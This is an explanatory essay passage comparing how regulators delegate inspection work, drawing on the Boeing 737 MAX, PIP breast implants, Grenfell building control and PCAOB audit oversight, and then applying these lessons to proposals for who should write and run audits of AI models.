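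The main reason for this arrangement is expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 or more. This exaggerates the gap, because most of Boeing's engineers never certify anything. But Boeing's ODA unit alone has more than twice as many people as the FAA has certification engineers.

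Boeing controls the unit members' pay and promotion, though it can't switch to a more lenient unit as a polluting plant in Gujarat could switch to a more lenient auditor. In the earlier model of the inspector's choice, V therefore represents a unit member's own career instead of a client's future business.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

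During development, Boeing had increased how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff responsible for the aircraft did not know about the change or did not understand its significance. By then, the agency had delegated most of the detailed certification work to Boeing's unit.

A review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people for about 1,500 unit members, or one for every 33. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee published results from Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried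 about the consequences of reporting it.

A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was an effective part of certification. FAA employees made some of the mistakes themselves. They decided how much training pilots would need, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled them about MCAS. An FAA engineer given the same incomplete information as a unit member might well have approved the system too. But delegation left fewer people at the FAA who knew the design well enough to notice that something was missing.

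### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority today

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve new unit members individually and give them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and anyone who interferes with a unit member's work can be fined. Before the FAA delegates findings on a new critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

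The Act left unit members on Boeing's payroll. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. The panel warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

The FAA has used short renewals to keep some pressure on Boeing. In 2022 it renewed the company's ODA for three years instead of the standard five, to see whether Boeing would make improvements, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). It granted another three years from June 2025. *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House* (Gill, 2025) reports that the agency considered the unit's independence, its safeguards against interference and its ability to audit itself.

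The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. This was an odd remedy for the MAX because the fault in MCAS was part of the approved design, so inspecting each finished aircraft more closely would not have revealed it.

FAA inspectors did not catch every production defect either. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*. The FAA was issuing the certificates for all new MAX aircraft at the time, so a government inspector must have approved this one.

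FAA officials had tried to return the authority to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the transportation department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and relied on only three inspections for the 787. They were more systematic the second time, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks from September 2025. The FAA (2026) says that production quality findings were "comparable" whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the authority to Boeing for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

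Alternating weeks allow a much better comparison than three inspections, but the FAA's announcement gives no figures. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and what it stood to gain from a good result. If final inspections rarely find anything, as the missing bolts suggest, similar results in Boeing's and the FAA's weeks would be little evidence of Boeing's honesty. The FAA makes a stronger argument in its September 2025 statement, that delegation frees inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Inspectors there have a better chance of noticing a missing bolt.

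### Medical devices: an outside certifier chosen by the manufacturer

In the EU, all medical devices except most of the simplest kinds need a certificate from a notified body before they can be sold. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has judged competent and "notified" to the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it to review the device's technical file and audit the factory. The notified body also makes the final decision on the certificate, which is valid throughout the EU.

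Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, abused this system for years by filling many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but gave notice each time, so PIP could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison in 2013.

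PIP deceived TÜV, so the case does not show that TÜV was lenient to keep a customer. The more obvious weakness was in how TÜV collected evidence. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's purchasing records, which would probably have shown that PIP bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. A government-funded inspector who made the same announced visits could also have missed the fraud.

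Stronger evidence about the choice of certifier came from journalists at the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph*. In 2012 they posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, similar in design to one already withdrawn for safety reasons. Some notified bodies were willing to approve it.

### Can patients sue the certifier?

A German woman with PIP implants, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court held that the rules then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible problem had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The Court left it to national law whether a notified body that failed to do so had to compensate patients.

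Schmitt lost because TÜV had no such evidence. But in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another PIP case that the certification rules exist partly to protect patients, so a negligent notified body can be liable to them. French courts disagreed for several years before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

### Stricter rules, then a shortage

In 2013, the Commission introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body alongside its national authority. Before this, a single lenient authority could let a careless notified body approve devices for the whole EU. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also requires unannounced factory audits at least once every five years and makes notified bodies rotate their auditors.

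Many notified bodies left the market or had to wait for approval under the new rules. About 80 had covered medical devices before the reforms, but only about 20 had approval when the regulation took effect. The number had recovered to around 50 by 2025. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake-Up*, a law firm's briefing, attributes backlogs and the risk of supply disruptions to limited capacity, strict rules and unclear guidance. The EU has had to give manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

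The shortage probably made notified bodies more independent. A manufacturer that has waited a year for a review is unlikely to leave a notified body for being strict, so p in the model falls. But the shortage also harms patients if useful devices arrive late or disappear from the market.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed loosening some of the rules. Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* explains that certificates would no longer expire after five years, and that the notified body would instead carry out periodic reviews based on the device's risk. Routine surveillance audits now take place at least once a year. Under the proposal they would take place every two years, and auditors could regularly do them remotely, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

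The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee supports simpler rules without lower safety standards. It also wants to halve small manufacturers' fees for certifying devices for children or rare conditions.

PIP passed eight audits in about ten years, so auditing less often may do little harm if each audit is better at detecting fraud. A remote auditor could read purchasing records as easily as one in the factory, but could not come across a barrel of industrial silicone in a storeroom by chance.

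### Building control in England

Since the 1980s, developers in England have been able to choose whether the local council or a private firm checks that most building work meets the regulations. The private firms were formerly called approved inspectors and are now called registered building control approvers. Whichever the developer chooses charges a fee to check the plans, visit the site and issue a certificate at the end. If a private firm cannot get a builder to correct a breach, it must hand the case to a public authority, which can take enforcement action.

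On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread rapidly through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that approved inspectors' commercial interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to protect the public.

However, the local council, not a private firm, had handled building control for the refurbishment that added the cladding. The inquiry found serious failings in the council's work too, and found that many building control officers, including those at councils, had come to see their job as helping developers. Competition can affect public inspectors this way too, because a council that loses work to private firms also loses the fees.

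Parliament had already ended the developer's choice for higher-risk buildings, which include residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Since October 2023, only the Building Safety Regulator can handle building control for them. It must approve the plans before construction starts and the finished building before anyone moves in.

The new regulator was supposed to decide on plans for new buildings within 12 weeks, but by 2025 many developers were waiting more than six months. The government responded with a fast-track process and brought more inspectors and engineers into the regulator itself. In Inside Housing's *BSR reforms should speed up processes, but concern remains around structure*, the lawyer Michael Wharfe welcomed this but warned that an industry-wide shortage of skilled staff would continue to cause delays. The regulator became a standalone body in January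 2026. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026) says that the regulator's performance is improving fast, but gives no figures.

Clients may soon lose their choice of inspector for all other building work too. In May 2026, an independent panel recommended a single building control system in which someone other than the client would assign the inspector, based on risk, competence and capacity. The government agreed with the panel's principles in July, according to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation*. It also plans a single regulator for construction, but not before 2028. In October, a minister said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026), that a full response to the panel was still to come.

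The plan resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, except that the inspector would have to suit the building. One drawback is that a developer with a slow inspector could no longer switch to another. The delays for tall buildings show how much this matters when inspectors are scarce. The government has provided £55 million to expand the building control workforce.

| Task | Boeing aircraft (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Most buildings (England) | Higher-risk buildings (England) |
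|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | FAA | EU legislators, with detail from private standards bodies | Government | Government |
| Choosing the inspector | Boeing proposes unit members and the FAA approves them | Manufacturer | Client | Building Safety Regulator |
| Paying | Boeing | Manufacturer | Client | Client, through the regulator |
| Collecting evidence | Boeing's engineers and unit members | Manufacturer and notified body | Council or private firm | Building Safety Regulator |
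| Judging it | Unit members, or the FAA for findings it keeps | Notified body | Council or private firm | Building Safety Regulator |
| Enforcing the result | FAA | National authority, and the notified body by withdrawing the certificate | Mainly the council | Building Safety Regulator |
| Supervising the inspector | FAA | National authority, with joint assessments | Building Safety Regulator | Housing ministry |

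### Who inspects the inspector?

Inspectors are often supervised through a chain, in which an accreditation body checks a certifier and the certifier checks a product. At Grenfell Tower, Arconic made the cladding panel, the British Board of Agrément (BBA) had issued a certificate for it, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited the BBA.

All three links failed. The inquiry found that Arconic had concealed test results showing how badly the panel performed in the form that builders later used on the tower. The BBA's certificate contained misleading statements about fire performance. UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. A second or third check adds little if each relies on information from the same manufacturer.

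Accreditation bodies can also have a conflict of interest, because certifiers pay them. EU law limits this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete. A certifier normally has to use its own country's body, so it can't look for a more lenient one. National bodies also evaluate each other, so the evaluators have expertise but will eventually be judged by their peers too.

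Even a good supervisor catches few mistakes directly. Suppose a certifier examines 1,000 products, of which 100 are dangerous. It rejects 80 of these and passes the other 20 along with the 900 safe ones. A supervisor who rechecks 5% of the 920 approved products will find one dangerous product on average. But if the prospect of a recheck makes the certifier careful enough to halve its mistakes, it will reject ten more dangerous products. Supervision therefore works mainly by making the certifier more careful. This depends on the certifier not knowing which products the supervisor will recheck.

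### The US audit regulator

Similarly, a public company's audit committee, a group of its directors, chooses an audit firm to check the accounts, and the company pays. Before 2002, American audit firms supervised each other through peer review. Deloitte gave its rival Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly after Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Congress replaced peer review of public company audits with oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation. The SEC, the financial markets regulator, in turn oversees the PCAOB, appointing its members and approving its budget and rules.

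| Task | Checking a company's accounts | Checking the audit firm's work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | A private accounting board recognised by the SEC | PCAOB, with SEC approval |
| Choosing the inspector | Company's audit committee | PCAOB assigns its own staff |
| Paying | Company | Public companies and brokers, through a levy |
| Collecting evidence | Audit firm | PCAOB |
| Judging it | Audit firm | PCAOB, with possible SEC review |
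| Enforcing the result | SEC | PCAOB and SEC |
| Supervising the inspector | PCAOB | SEC and Congress |

For 2026, the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million. Each company's share depends on its stock market value. A company with 0.1% of the total market value would pay about $280,000, regardless of the PCAOB's opinion of its auditor. The SEC can still reduce the levy, which is 18.4% lower in 2026 than in 2025.

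The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 public companies and inspects most others at least once every three years. It reviews some of each firm's audits for what it calls Part I.A deficiencies, cases where the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* points out that the PCAOB picks most of these audits because they seem risky. Its deficiency rates therefore don't represent all audits.

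A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the CAQ, which represents the audit profession, counts only one restatement (a formal correction of published accounts) among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. This is reassuring, although a weak audit is also less likely to find an error that needs correcting.

The importance of surprise became clear when KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its staff used them to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

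### Do the inspections improve audits?

Some of the best evidence comes from foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Their auditors had to register with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, did not let the board inspect them. In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. He found no such differences before the inspections began.

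Countries that refused inspections could differ in other ways, but those differences could explain the result only if they started affecting audits at about the same time as the inspections. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the possibility of inspection makes auditors more careful.

The deficiency rates are harder to interpret because they depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). It then fell to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, when staff examined parts of 780 audits, according to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) fell from 20% to 8%. Their rate had also been low in 2020, at 12%, before it rose to 26% in 2022, according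 to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the audits improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. But the calculation doesn't show whether the fall came from better audits, more lenient inspectors or a change in which audits the PCAOB selects.

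Kramer suspects the PCAOB of leniency. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would have abolished it. The Senate removed that provision. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft inspection report, then ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. In 2025 the board gave all four Big Four reports the same date, but in 2026 it dated two of them 21 May and the others 12 June and 22 July. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings in the meantime. He admits this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential.

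Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms This Year* objects that the new leaders were not yet in office during the 2025 inspections. They are therefore unlikely to have influenced the inspectors' work on site, but this does not rule out Kramer's suspicion about the reports, which the board approved after the new leaders arrived.

Other firms' results also make favouritism towards the Big Four a less likely explanation. Jha reports that the rate for the largest American firms outside the global networks fell even further, from 52% to 18%. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, so the inspectors can't have become equally lenient with everyone. Canada's national audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, almost the same as the year before. Accounting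 Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings rose internationally. The improvement in the United States may still be real, but these results suggest that no worldwide change in auditing explains it.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says the board is studying the causes. It is also considering changes to its inspections. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. In November 2026 the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

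Letting outsiders see enough to judge the PCAOB's work would help more than adding another supervisor above the SEC, because the same question would then arise about that supervisor. For example, if the board had to publish how many draft findings it dropped and why, investors would not have to guess from the dates on the reports. Researchers could also compare deficiency rates with later restatements, although serious errors can take years to surface.

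### Does delegation move the blame?

Producers usually remain responsible for their products after inspection. In his or her October answer, the minister said that whoever carries out building work in England remains responsible for complying with the regulations even after receiving a completion certificate. Similarly, Boeing could not blame the 737 MAX crashes on the FAA's approval of the aircraft. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Prosecutors later accused it of breaching that agreement, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after the company reached a new deal.

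A private certifier may share liability with the producer, as TÜV Rheinland did in France. This matters most to victims when the producer cannot pay, as when PIP went bankrupt in 2010. But if courts made certifiers pay for every fraud they missed, their insurance could become so expensive that many would leave the market, and Europe already has too few notified bodies.

Regulators seldom have to pay damages when something they approved proves defective. In the *Varig Airlines* case (1984), people who had lost relatives or property in aircraft fires sued the US government because the FAA or its predecessor had approved the aircraft. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the law shields the government from lawsuits over policy choices, such as how closely to inspect a manufacturer's work. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991), Britain's highest court held that a council that had approved defective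 foundations was not liable for a homeowner's financial loss.

Courts have some reason to shield regulators from liability. If taxpayers had to compensate everyone harmed by a missed defect, they would in effect be insuring the manufacturer. But this protection means a regulator can delegate badly without paying damages, so elected politicians have to hold it to account. Congress did so after the 737 MAX crashes, when its investigators obtained and published Boeing's internal documents. The PCAOB's draft inspection reports remain confidential, but Kramer argues that the law probably allows Congress to demand those as well.

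## Rules for deciding who should do what

Governments decided piecemeal, often after a disaster, who inspects aircraft, implants and company accounts. A government now setting up oversight of AI could instead start from a general rule for which checks to do itself and which to leave to others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in nine existing regimes.

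Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The researchers use "audit" for all these checks and for tests of AI models, and divide each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

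### Seven factors and four kinds of auditor

The researchers expected the choice of auditor to depend on seven features of an industry and its audits. They rated each feature high, medium or low, using a proxy measure that others could look up.

| Factor | What it asks | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | How poorly do people understand the risks? | Length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft |
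| Potential for externalities | How badly could outsiders get hurt? | Entries in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Public salience | How much does the public care? | Number of Google News results |
| Market size and concentration | Do a few firms dominate? | Herfindahl index |
| Verification costs | How hard is it to check a firm's claims? | Invasiveness of the test procedure |
| Information sensitivity | How much harm could a leak do? | Government secrecy rules |
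| Skill specificity | How rare are the necessary skills? | Salaries in comparable jobs |

The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. For AI, the researchers assumed two companies with 25% each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875. An index above 1,000 counts as high.

Stein and colleagues group four of the factors under the term "criticality": uncertain risks, serious harm to outsiders, costly verification and sensitive information. The more critical an audit is, the more it matters that the auditor is independent. The researchers compare four kinds of auditor.

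| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Under public scrutiny | Slow to expand | Can build it if the public cares about the risk | Legal powers and security clearances |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Needs to do good work to be reappointed | Slowed by tendering | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | Tempted to be lenient to be rehired | Expands with demand | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
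| The company's own auditors | Share the company's interests | Available at once | Know the product best | Usually the fullest |

These are idealised types. In practice, an auditor appointed by a public body may also sell consulting services to the company it audits.

### The three-step rule

The rule for choosing among these auditors has three steps:

1. **Criticality.** If the audit is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. The company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
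2. **Efficiency.** The next question is who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply. A public body can cope with a few large audits, but thousands of small ones call for private auditors.
3. **Suitable auditor.** The government then picks the kind of auditor whose strengths match what the first two steps require.

Radio devices pose little danger, and there are too many of them for the American regulator to test. Private bodies therefore collect and judge the evidence while the regulator supervises them. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, the nuclear regulator and the plant both collect evidence, but only the regulator judges it.

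The researchers apply the rule to audits of an AI company's governance, its security and its models. Model audits differ in how much the evaluator can see. In a black-box test, she gives the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer could. In a white-box test, she can also examine its internal workings. A grey-box test gives her a level of access between the two.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and require sensitive information and grey-box or white-box access. The testing team might include officials, outside experts and senior staff from the company. Private auditors could handle governance audits, most security audits and simple black-box tests. The public body would accredit these auditors and penalise bad work.

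### What the scores can support

To compare industries, the researchers gave each factor 3 points for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low, then averaged the points for each industry. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, life sciences (the medical software case) 2.29 and online platforms 2.0. Defence contractors and power grids scored 1.86, credit ratings 1.5, and accounting and telecoms 1.43. This order is close to the researchers' ranking of the industries by how much public bodies take part in their audits.

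However, the study records who audits but doesn't measure how well they do it. The researchers assume that a regime works if its auditors suit the conditions in the industry, but a rule based on what governments already do will reproduce their mistakes. Aviation, for example, ranks second for public involvement, even though the FAA had delegated most of the detailed certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own unit.

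The close match is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers based their cut-offs partly on the same nine cases. With so few cases, one doubtful rating can change the order. Life sciences got a "high" for harm to outsiders because of a risk register entry on accidents with dangerous goods, with a "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1% to 5%. Under the study's own cut-offs, the rating should be "low", which would reduce the industry's score to 2.0, level with online platforms. The nuclear score leaves out one of the seven factors, and including it would give 2.57, still the highest.

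Some of the proxies are also unreliable. A search for "cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million news results, while one for "cybersecurity power grid" returned about 50,000. Such a large gap is probably due more to the search terms than to what the public fears.

Averaging is also a problem because it gives every factor the same weight and combines factors that can support opposite choices. The possibility of a catastrophe is a reason to use a public auditor, while a shortage of skills may be a reason to hire a private one, but both raise the score.

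Advanced AI scored between 1.7, just above credit ratings, and 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Half of that range comes from harm to outsiders and information sensitivity, each of which the researchers thought could be anything from low to high. A government therefore can't use the score to decide how to treat AI as a whole. The rule is more useful for a particular test, because it is much easier to judge whether that test involves secret information or could reveal a serious danger.

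### How many public staff?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff to audit AI, if the risks remain high and a few companies dominate. They took the number of people regulators employ for similar work in other industries and scaled it by revenue. The FAA had about 1,820 people for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars. They put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, so the same ratio gives about 720 people. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000.

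The industry's revenue has since passed that figure. At $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 people. But a company that sells four times as much access to the same model still has only one model to test, and the researchers acknowledge that revenue may be a poor guide to the demand for audits.

The number of models is a better starting point. The researchers also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work a thorough audit would take. The estimates were 10 to 100 people for a month to probe a model for dangerous knowledge, another 10 to 100 to run white-box tests of its capabilities and tendencies, and 3 to 20 to judge the results. That makes 23 to 220 person-months per model. A public body that tested ten models a year would need the equivalent of about 19 to 183 full-time staff, before overheads. It would need hundreds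 only if it tested more models or the higher estimates are right.

### Who should write the tests?

The three-step rule gives little guidance on developing the method, because all four kinds of auditor may contribute to it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, concentrate on that stage. They describe four approaches:

- **A government AI institute writes the test.** This protects secrets and keeps the work independent of the company, but it is expensive and does little to develop expertise outside government.
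- **The institute writes it with outside experts on contract.** This adds specialist knowledge and still allows the use of classified information, but the two sides have to coordinate.
- **Outsiders write it with a grant.** They can experiment and repeat each other's work, but the government has less control over quality. The money may come from a public body, a foundation or an AI company.
- **The AI company writes it.** The company has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it benefits from a test that its model will pass.

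To choose who should write a test, a government first asks who is able to. The risk may require specialist knowledge or classified information, and the method may require money, technical skill or deep access to the model. The government then asks which of the capable candidates would be fastest and whether they are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government also asks whether a public body could tell if the finished test didn't work. Speed matters most when serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists.

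The co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of two outside organisations that develop AI tests, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Their employers could therefore benefit from public money for test development.

### Three tasks

The two schemes can be combined, since one mainly covers who writes a test and the other who runs it and judges the result.

| Task | Who writes the test or checklist | Who runs it and judges the result |
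|---|---|---|
| A test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, using classified data | Government, perhaps with cleared experts | Government, or cleared experts it appoints |
| A public benchmark | Outside researchers or AI companies | The company or a private evaluator, under public oversight |
| A review of a company's safety procedures | Private specialists and government together | A private auditor, under public oversight |

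The classified data largely settles the pathogen case, but the answer is less clear for tests that don't need such data. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological risk, such as testing how well a model helps with laboratory problems, needs no security clearance. They would have governments fund several outside groups to write these tests and perhaps require AI companies to write some too. But the possible harm is just as serious, so the three-step rule would still favour having a public body run any test that needs deep access to the model. A government could therefore pay outsiders to write such a test and have its own staff run it.

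A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone can use, such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Running standard benchmarks takes one to three people about a week, according to estimates collected by Stein and colleagues, so repeating them as a back-check takes little work. A company could reasonably run the benchmark itself if someone else sometimes repeated it. However, the published questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case a repeat would produce the same misleading score. The person doing the back-check therefore also needs similar questions that nobody has published.

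An auditor reviews safety procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff about how the company identifies risks, who is responsible for them and what happens in an emergency. This review doesn't test a model, so the scheme for developing evaluations doesn't cover it, but the same criteria favour people who know how to audit management systems. Such auditors already exist in other industries, and they don't need access to the model.

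Stein and colleagues suggest that auditors could be assigned from a pool by expertise, but their rule would also let the company choose its auditor if the review is routine enough. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to prefer the pool, especially because a back-check could not easily show that a document review was too lenient.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) would give private bodies a much larger role. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a scheme could regulate.

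Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and officials struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements as quickly as AI changes. But if they leave the requirements to industry, unelected people will decide how much risk the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to set the outcomes, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

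A government might, for example, limit how often banks' AI systems approve fraudulent transactions. One private regulator might send inspectors, while another might build software that samples the transactions automatically. If the software keeps these approvals within the limit at a lower cost, banks will switch to the regulator that offers it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would develop such technology itself. They also expect private regulators to work across borders, licensed by each government.

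In this scheme, the private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks compliance. The government keeps lead responsibility because it sets outcomes and can withdraw licences, but unlike the FTC in horse racing, it does not approve each rule.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the pair's earlier paper, addresses the objection that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. It argues that the government would enforce public goals, so private regulators would compete only in other ways, such as on price.

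This is a good reply for fraud, which happens often enough for a government to measure, but a much weaker one for rare disasters. Suppose careful oversight leaves a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and lax oversight leaves 2%. After five years, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of having had no catastrophe, and the lax one still has a 90% chance. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires the technical expertise that Hadfield and Clark think it lacks.

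### Rewarding strict regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government could keep private regulators strict. In their model, a regulator either invests in good tests or does almost nothing. AI companies see which it has chosen and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. When good tests cost more than the regulator earns from them, it does not invest without government help. Paying every regulator the same amount does not solve this, because those that do almost nothing are paid too.

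If regulators earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a regulator whose tests lead every company to behave safely earns nothing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected.

Suppose the payment is $2 million per company and good tests cost $1 million. A regulator that deters all unsafe behaviour loses $1 million under the bounty but makes $1 million under the vigilant incentive. A lazy regulator with an unsafe client keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers what it missed. If the chance of discovery is d, the lazy regulator can expect to make $2(1 − d) million, so good tests pay better only if d is above 0.5.

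The government therefore has to check the companies closely enough to find what the regulators overlook, and Bova and colleagues agree that it needs strong monitoring capacity of its own. They also find that a regulatory market balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation when nobody knows how great the risks are. But this result comes from a model with assumed costs and behaviour, since no such market for AI was available to study.

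### Private governance in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit AI developers once a year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

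Ball argues that the courts are a poor way to govern misuse of a technology as general as AI. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone, and a developer can't foresee everything that people might do with a model. Without another system, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first AI standards case by case. He wants several private bodies, so that they can try different methods and competition limits the cost of compliance.

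To discourage leniency, the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent private body, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's disaster could end that protection. The polluting plants in Gujarat had no comparable reason to want a strict auditor.

The threat of revoking a body's licence becomes less credible as more developers use that body. If one body had certified most of the industry, revocation would expose all those developers at once, and the commission might hesitate. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct. Periodic reviews of each body would also give the commission a chance to act before a disaster. But the commission would lack broad power to make rules, so it could not simply replace a standard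 it considered too weak.

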